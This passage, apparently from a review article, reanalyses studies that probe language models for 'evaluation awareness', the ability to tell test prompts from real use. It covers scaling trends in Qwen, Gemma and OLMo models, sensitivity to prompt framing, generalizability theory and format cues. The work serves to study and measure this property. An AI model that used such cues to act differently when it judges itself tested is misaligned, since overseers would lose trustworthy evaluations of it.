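Manek doesn't report a correlation, but it can be calculated from the published scores. Across the six Qwen models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of size is −0.12, which is practically no trend. Across all 11 models it is −0.55, just short of the magnitude of 0.60 needed for significance. Without Gemma 2 27B it would be −0.39. These results contradict a law that the score rises with size in every model family, but they don't establish that it generally falls.

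The fall in Gemma 2 is too large to be explained by which 400 items were in the scoring set. However, the largest model's score of 0.586 is below the 0.599 average for arbitrary directions at a single layer in Noël's models. The probe may have detected nothing about evaluation in that model, perhaps because the model lacks the distinction or because the probe built from these pairs missed it.

Manek also tested the contamination explanation on the scoring set itself, because the earlier evidence of contamination in Qwen came from mathematics benchmarks. In one test, each model continued a question from its first 60 percent. The continuations overlapped little with the real endings, scoring between 0.114 and 0.158 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Qwen did not stand out. In the other test, Manek compared the probabilities the models assigned to the scoring items and to similar items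 from the same benchmark. A model that had memorised the scoring items should assign them higher probability, but all 11 models assigned them lower probability.

The second test is weaker than it looks because, as Noël points out, it compares texts in different formats, and format alone can make a text harder to predict. Neither test would detect a model that had merely been trained on a lot of text about AI evaluations.

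The trend differed again when Manek asked each model directly to classify the same 400 items as evaluation or deployment. In Gemma 2, accuracy fell with size from 0.770 to 0.507, in line with the probe. Four of the six Qwen 2.5 models, including the three largest, were clearly above chance. Their accuracy had a correlation with size of about 0.55, compared with −0.12 for the probe, but neither value is significant with only six models. Manek used only one wording of the question and notes that another could have changed the results.

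### What the shared pairs rule out

More pairs of the same kind would hardly have changed the results of either study. The directions from two halves of Manek's released set had a cosine of 0.931. If the pairs behave like independent draws, the directions from two separate sets of about 200 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.96 with each other, and each would have a cosine of about 0.98 with the direction from unlimited pairs.

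The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that evaluation awareness does not rise steadily with size in Qwen 2.5, that some Qwen 2.5 models peak in late layers, and that the 32-billion-parameter model peaks at the second layer. Their main analyses have no models in common, so they disagree partly over whether the Qwen results should count and partly because they tested different generations of the other model families.

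### The same models under 36 framings

To test whether the trend depends on the wording used to signal an evaluation, Noël paired each of his six evaluation framings with each of his six deployment framings. For example, one evaluation framing describes a trial monitored by human supervisors, and one deployment framing describes a private chat with an ordinary person. He computed a direction for each of the 36 combinations in four Qwen 2.5 models and scored it on the usual 400 items. The task text never changed, so directions from the same model could differ only because of the framing.

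The table shows the scores for one evaluation framing, the monitored trial, against three deployment framings. Each entry is 0.5 plus the score's distance from 0.5, so that reversed classes also count as separation.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.670 | 0.676 | 0.689 | 0.717 | 0.94 |
| Production API | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.747 | 0.630 | −0.02 |
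| Private chat | 0.742 | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.688 | −0.82 |

A researcher who had written only the first of these would have reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size, and one who had written only the last would have reported that it declines. But the correlations make the contrast look larger than it is. The rise in the first row is only 0.047 from the smallest model to the largest. The decline in the last row comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three are within 0.002 of each other.

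The next table gives the correlations for all 36 combinations, under Noël's short names for the framings.

| Evaluation framing | Private chat | IDE | Agent | Advice | Support | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | −0.82 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Red team | −0.99 | −0.74 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Benchmark | 0.00 | −0.99 | −0.67 | −0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Certification | −0.94 | −0.80 | 0.25 | −0.26 | −0.62 | −0.53 |
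| Rubric | −0.70 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Leaderboard | −0.17 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.03 |

The values range from −0.988 to 0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Every row and column contains both. Nine of the 15 negative values involve the private chat or the certification framing, so a different choice of six framings on each side could have changed the proportion of positive values considerably.

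This spread alone proves little. With four models and no real trend, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely if the errors are normally distributed. Thirty-six such correlations would typically run from about −0.95 to 0.95, with half positive. Noël calculates that random slopes would also include both positive and negative values within each of the six evaluation framings 83 percent of the time.

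Splitting the scoring items gives better evidence. Noël divided the 400 items into two random halves 20 times and estimated the slope for each framing combination on each half. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set. If the slopes had come from noise in the scoring items, the halves would not have agreed. The order of these four models therefore changes with the combination of framings but is largely repeatable for a given combination.

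Noël discloses that an earlier version of this analysis required the halves to agree on the sign of the slope in at least 75 percent of cases, and they agreed in 70 percent. He then restricted the test to the steepest quarter of the slopes, and it passed. In the published version he dropped that restriction and based the conclusion only on comparing the correlation of 0.874 with the threshold he had originally set for it. The failed test doesn't contradict the high correlation, because slopes near zero have no stable sign, but it means that the sign is unpredictable for many combinations.

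### Results in two more families

Noël repeated the experiment on Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The reliability in the last column measures, from 0 to 1, how well a single framing combination ranks the models. The Qwen 2.5 figure comes from a slightly different calculation than the 0.018 in the main analysis.

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Positive | Share of variance due to the model | Reliability |
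|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to 0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to 0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to 0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In all three families, most framings show evaluation awareness rising with model size, but some show it falling. In Qwen3, where six models allow a stricter test, the most negative correlation is well short of the 0.811 magnitude needed for significance, while the most positive is almost perfect. The replications are therefore more favorable to the 2025 claim than the Qwen 2.5 results are. Still, a study using a single framing chosen at random would find a negative correlation one time in three in Qwen3 and one time in six in OLMo-2.

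The model families also differed in how many of the six evaluation framings could give either sign, depending on the deployment framing: all six in Qwen 2.5, two in Qwen3 and three in OLMo-2. Noël concludes that the qualitative result, but not the size of the effect, carries over to other families.

### Why framing does not explain the published disagreement

Noël attributes the disagreement between the two published studies to framing, because both of their correlations lie within the range he found. This argument is weak because that range, from −0.988 to 0.939, includes nearly every possible correlation. More importantly, Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek built their directions from the same 203 pairs, so the wording of the contrast can't be the reason their trends differ. The two studies did test different models, and they may have formatted the prompts differently.

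The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that either group could have found a different trend in the same models if it had started with different wording. The published trends describe how a set of models responds to one kind of direct question, and neither study tested whether its trend holds for evaluation awareness in general.

The same problem affects the decision to leave out Qwen. Noël reasons that contamination is a property of a model and should raise its score under any framing. In his data, the smaller Qwen 2.5 models outscored the larger ones under 18 of the 36 combinations. The smallest model ranked first under 11 and the largest under 14. High scores in small Qwen models therefore don't show that those models had seen the test, though they don't rule it out.

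### Generalizability theory

Noël measured the effect of framing with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for scores that depend on choices about how to measure them. An exam grade, for example, depends on the student, the questions and the examiner. In the theory's terms, the student is the object of measurement, and the questions and examiners are facets. Researchers divide the variation in grades among the object, the facets and their interactions, then use the result to predict how reliable the grades would be with more questions or examiners.

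Here the object is the model, and the facets are the framings and the scoring items. For k framings and n blocks of items, the reliability of a ranking is

reliability = M/(M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models after averaging over framings and items. F is the variance from different framings favouring different models, I is the corresponding variance for items, and R is the remaining variance. The formula leaves out any framing effect that raises all models' scores equally, since that would not change their order. A second version for absolute scores includes such effects and gives a lower value, 0.014 instead of 0.018 for the usual design.

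The model accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in Noël's scores. Adding items barely improves the usual design's reliability of 0.018 because it shrinks only I/n and R/(kn) in the formula. F stays at full size, so even with unlimited items the reliability would reach only 0.021, which implies that F is about 47 times M. Adding framings shrinks F/k, so it can raise the reliability to 0.541. The remaining error then comes from differences in how the models respond to particular items.

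Kendall's W offers a way to compare the rankings without the formula. It ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Across the 36 combinations it was 0.066, compared with a median of 0.740 in simulated experiments of the same shape where the models did differ. Averaging over all the framings also narrowed the range of the four models' scores, from 0.102 as published to 0.023.

The number of framings a study needs depends on how much the models really differ. Researchers usually aim for a reliability of 0.80. If the models differed by as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough. With the differences Noël measured in Qwen 2.5, adding framings would not raise reliability to 0.80 unless the study also added items. In OLMo-2, where the models differed more, ten framings would be enough.

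These counts must refer to framings, not combinations. Noël's 36 combinations reuse the same 12 framings, so they contain less information than 36 unrelated contrasts would. Treating them as unrelated would raise the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

Details of the procedure had an even larger effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the measurement that all fit the published description. They differed in which layers were searched, which tokens were averaged, whether long prompts were cut, and which invisible characters marked the ends of lines. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, changing the line endings reversed the sign of a headline result.

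A similar problem appears when researchers ask models directly instead of probing them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested 12 models on telling evaluation transcripts from transcripts of real use, and found that the prompts that work best for one model family do not carry over to others. Using a fixed set of prompts for every model lowered some AUROCs by up to 0.08, which is nearly as large as the published spread between the four Qwen 2.5 models.

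### Surface cues in the scoring set

Even with better framings, a classifier could predict the labels of the 400 scoring items from their wording alone. The word-count classifier scored 0.993 on them but only 0.515 with shuffled labels, so it was not simply overfitting. A probe could therefore do well on this set without detecting anything about evaluation. Word counts are not necessarily a better detector than a probe, though, because the classifier learned from labelled scoring items and the probes did not.

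This helps explain why even arbitrary directions score above 0.5. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes of scoring items, and let V be the total variance of the activations within the classes. For a random direction, the expected squared distance between the classes, in units of the spread within them, is about

|δ|²/V

If the classes differed only along one ordinary direction among thousands, this ratio would be tiny. Noël found it 100 to 1,000 times larger, because differences in wording and format affect many directions at once. The formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and the measured value was 0.599.

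The null score differs between models, so ranking them by raw score to find a size trend mixes differences in the null with differences in what the probe detects. On Manek's pairs, the null score was 70 to 116 percent of the published values. For the smallest Qwen 2.5 model it averaged 0.648 or 0.706, depending on the prompt format, compared with 0.703 or 0.720 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

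Subtracting the null did not reveal a rise with model size. In Noël's own directions for Qwen 2.5, the two smaller models scored on average 0.85 and 0.68 standard deviations above their nulls, while the two larger ones scored 0.36 and 0.28 below. The correction made the differences between models more reliable, but half of the models scored below their nulls, so the corrected scores rank models partly by how badly their directions failed.

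*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested the role of format directly. Devbunova trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate 1,076 benchmark questions from the same number of real user prompts of similar length. A language model then rewrote user prompts as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. The probes classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten prompts as evaluation. Rewriting the prompts in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect.

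Devbunova then trained new probes on data in which both classes appeared in both formats. The error on the rewritten prompts fell to 7.2 percent, and the probe correctly classified all of the conversational evaluation prompts, which the first probe had missed entirely. She takes this as a sign that the model represents context separately from format. But the probe may instead have learned to recognise the sources, since the conversational evaluation prompts all came from one dialogue dataset and the deployment prompts from another collection. The failure of the first probe is the stronger result, and more benchmark questions and user prompts of the same kind would not have prevented it.

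### What the reanalysis left standing

The 2025 trend held after the only correction Noël could apply. Larger models usually have more layers to search, which alone could make scores rise with size. Noël estimated the gain from the search for each of the 15 models and subtracted it. The gain was 30 percent of the reported value for the median model, but its correlation with size was only 0.146. Subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size from 0.600 to 0.561, which is still significant for 15 independent models.

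This correction addresses only the search over layers, which is the mildest of Noël's objections. The trend remains after the correction, but nobody has tested it against his stronger objections. Noël did not rerun the 15 models with meaningless directions built from the same pairs, which would have required running models of up to 70 billion parameters, and he did not test the models under other framings.

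Noël could apply the stronger null to Manek's Qwen 2.5 scores, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored below it with both prompt formats. The data therefore do not show that evaluation awareness drops at that size, though the dip there is one of the main reasons the Qwen curve looks irregular. Manek's objection to a universal law is less affected, because a law that predicts a steady rise in this score still fails for these models.

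Noël found two released files of layer-by-layer scores in which the layers and items were swapped and the layer counts did not match the models named. Using the files as stored reproduced the published figure, but swapping the axes back did not. The sign of the published relationship with model size depended on which version was correct. Noël does not say which study the files came from and takes no position on which version was intended. If they came from the 15-model study, the correlation of 0.600 also depends on which version is correct.

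Noël's own study has limits too. The main figures rest on four models from one family. He also wrote all the framings himself, and they are not a random sample of what other researchers would write, so the share of variance due to framing might be smaller or larger in practice. Tests with more families were inconclusive. With seven models from three families, the reliability of a comparison between families on one framing was 0.00002. Adding three SmolLM2 models raised it to 0.640, but all three have fewer than two billion parameters. Noël does not count the apparent improvement as evidence because it came from mixing family with size.

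### Later measurements and the authors' response

Noël contacted both groups about the files and reports no reply. Heidari and colleagues still cited the 2025 claim in August 2026 as a reason to expect evaluation awareness to persist. Their own results show that training can change the score while size stays fixed. In two OLMo-3 models, separation improved significantly after the first stage of instruction training, and the direction changed too, with cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 between the directions before and after. Models of different sizes may also have been trained differently, and a plot of score against size does not show this.

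The closest thing to a response is a September 2026 paper co-written by the 2025 study's lead author, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026). It restates the scaling claim without mentioning Manek or Noël. Singh and Chaudhary applied nearly the same method to six models and found peak AUROCs of about 0.61, 0.75 and 0.79 for Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. Across all six models, the scores' distance from 0.5 correlates with the logarithm of model size at about 0.92.

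The rise is clear, but much of it is not new evidence. Five of the six models come from the Gemma 3 and Phi-3 families in the 2025 study, which used the same pairs and scoring set. The peaks also depend on isolated layers. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, layer 13 scored 0.75, while the layers on either side scored 0.44. Gemma 2, the previous generation, showed the opposite trend with the same pairs.

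Singh and Chaudhary also propose that larger models recognise tests differently from smaller ones. They asked the models to explain their classifications and had another language model sort the explanations. In the three models with fewer than five billion parameters, 90 to 96 percent of the explanations referred to the prompt's format or to artificial-looking details. In the two models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, 60 to 66 percent did, and more referred to a known benchmark or to the prompt's purpose. The researchers acknowledge that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. If the pattern is real, a single AUROC score cannot show it, because a small model that reacts to answer options could score the same on these 400 items as a large one that infers a prompt's purpose.
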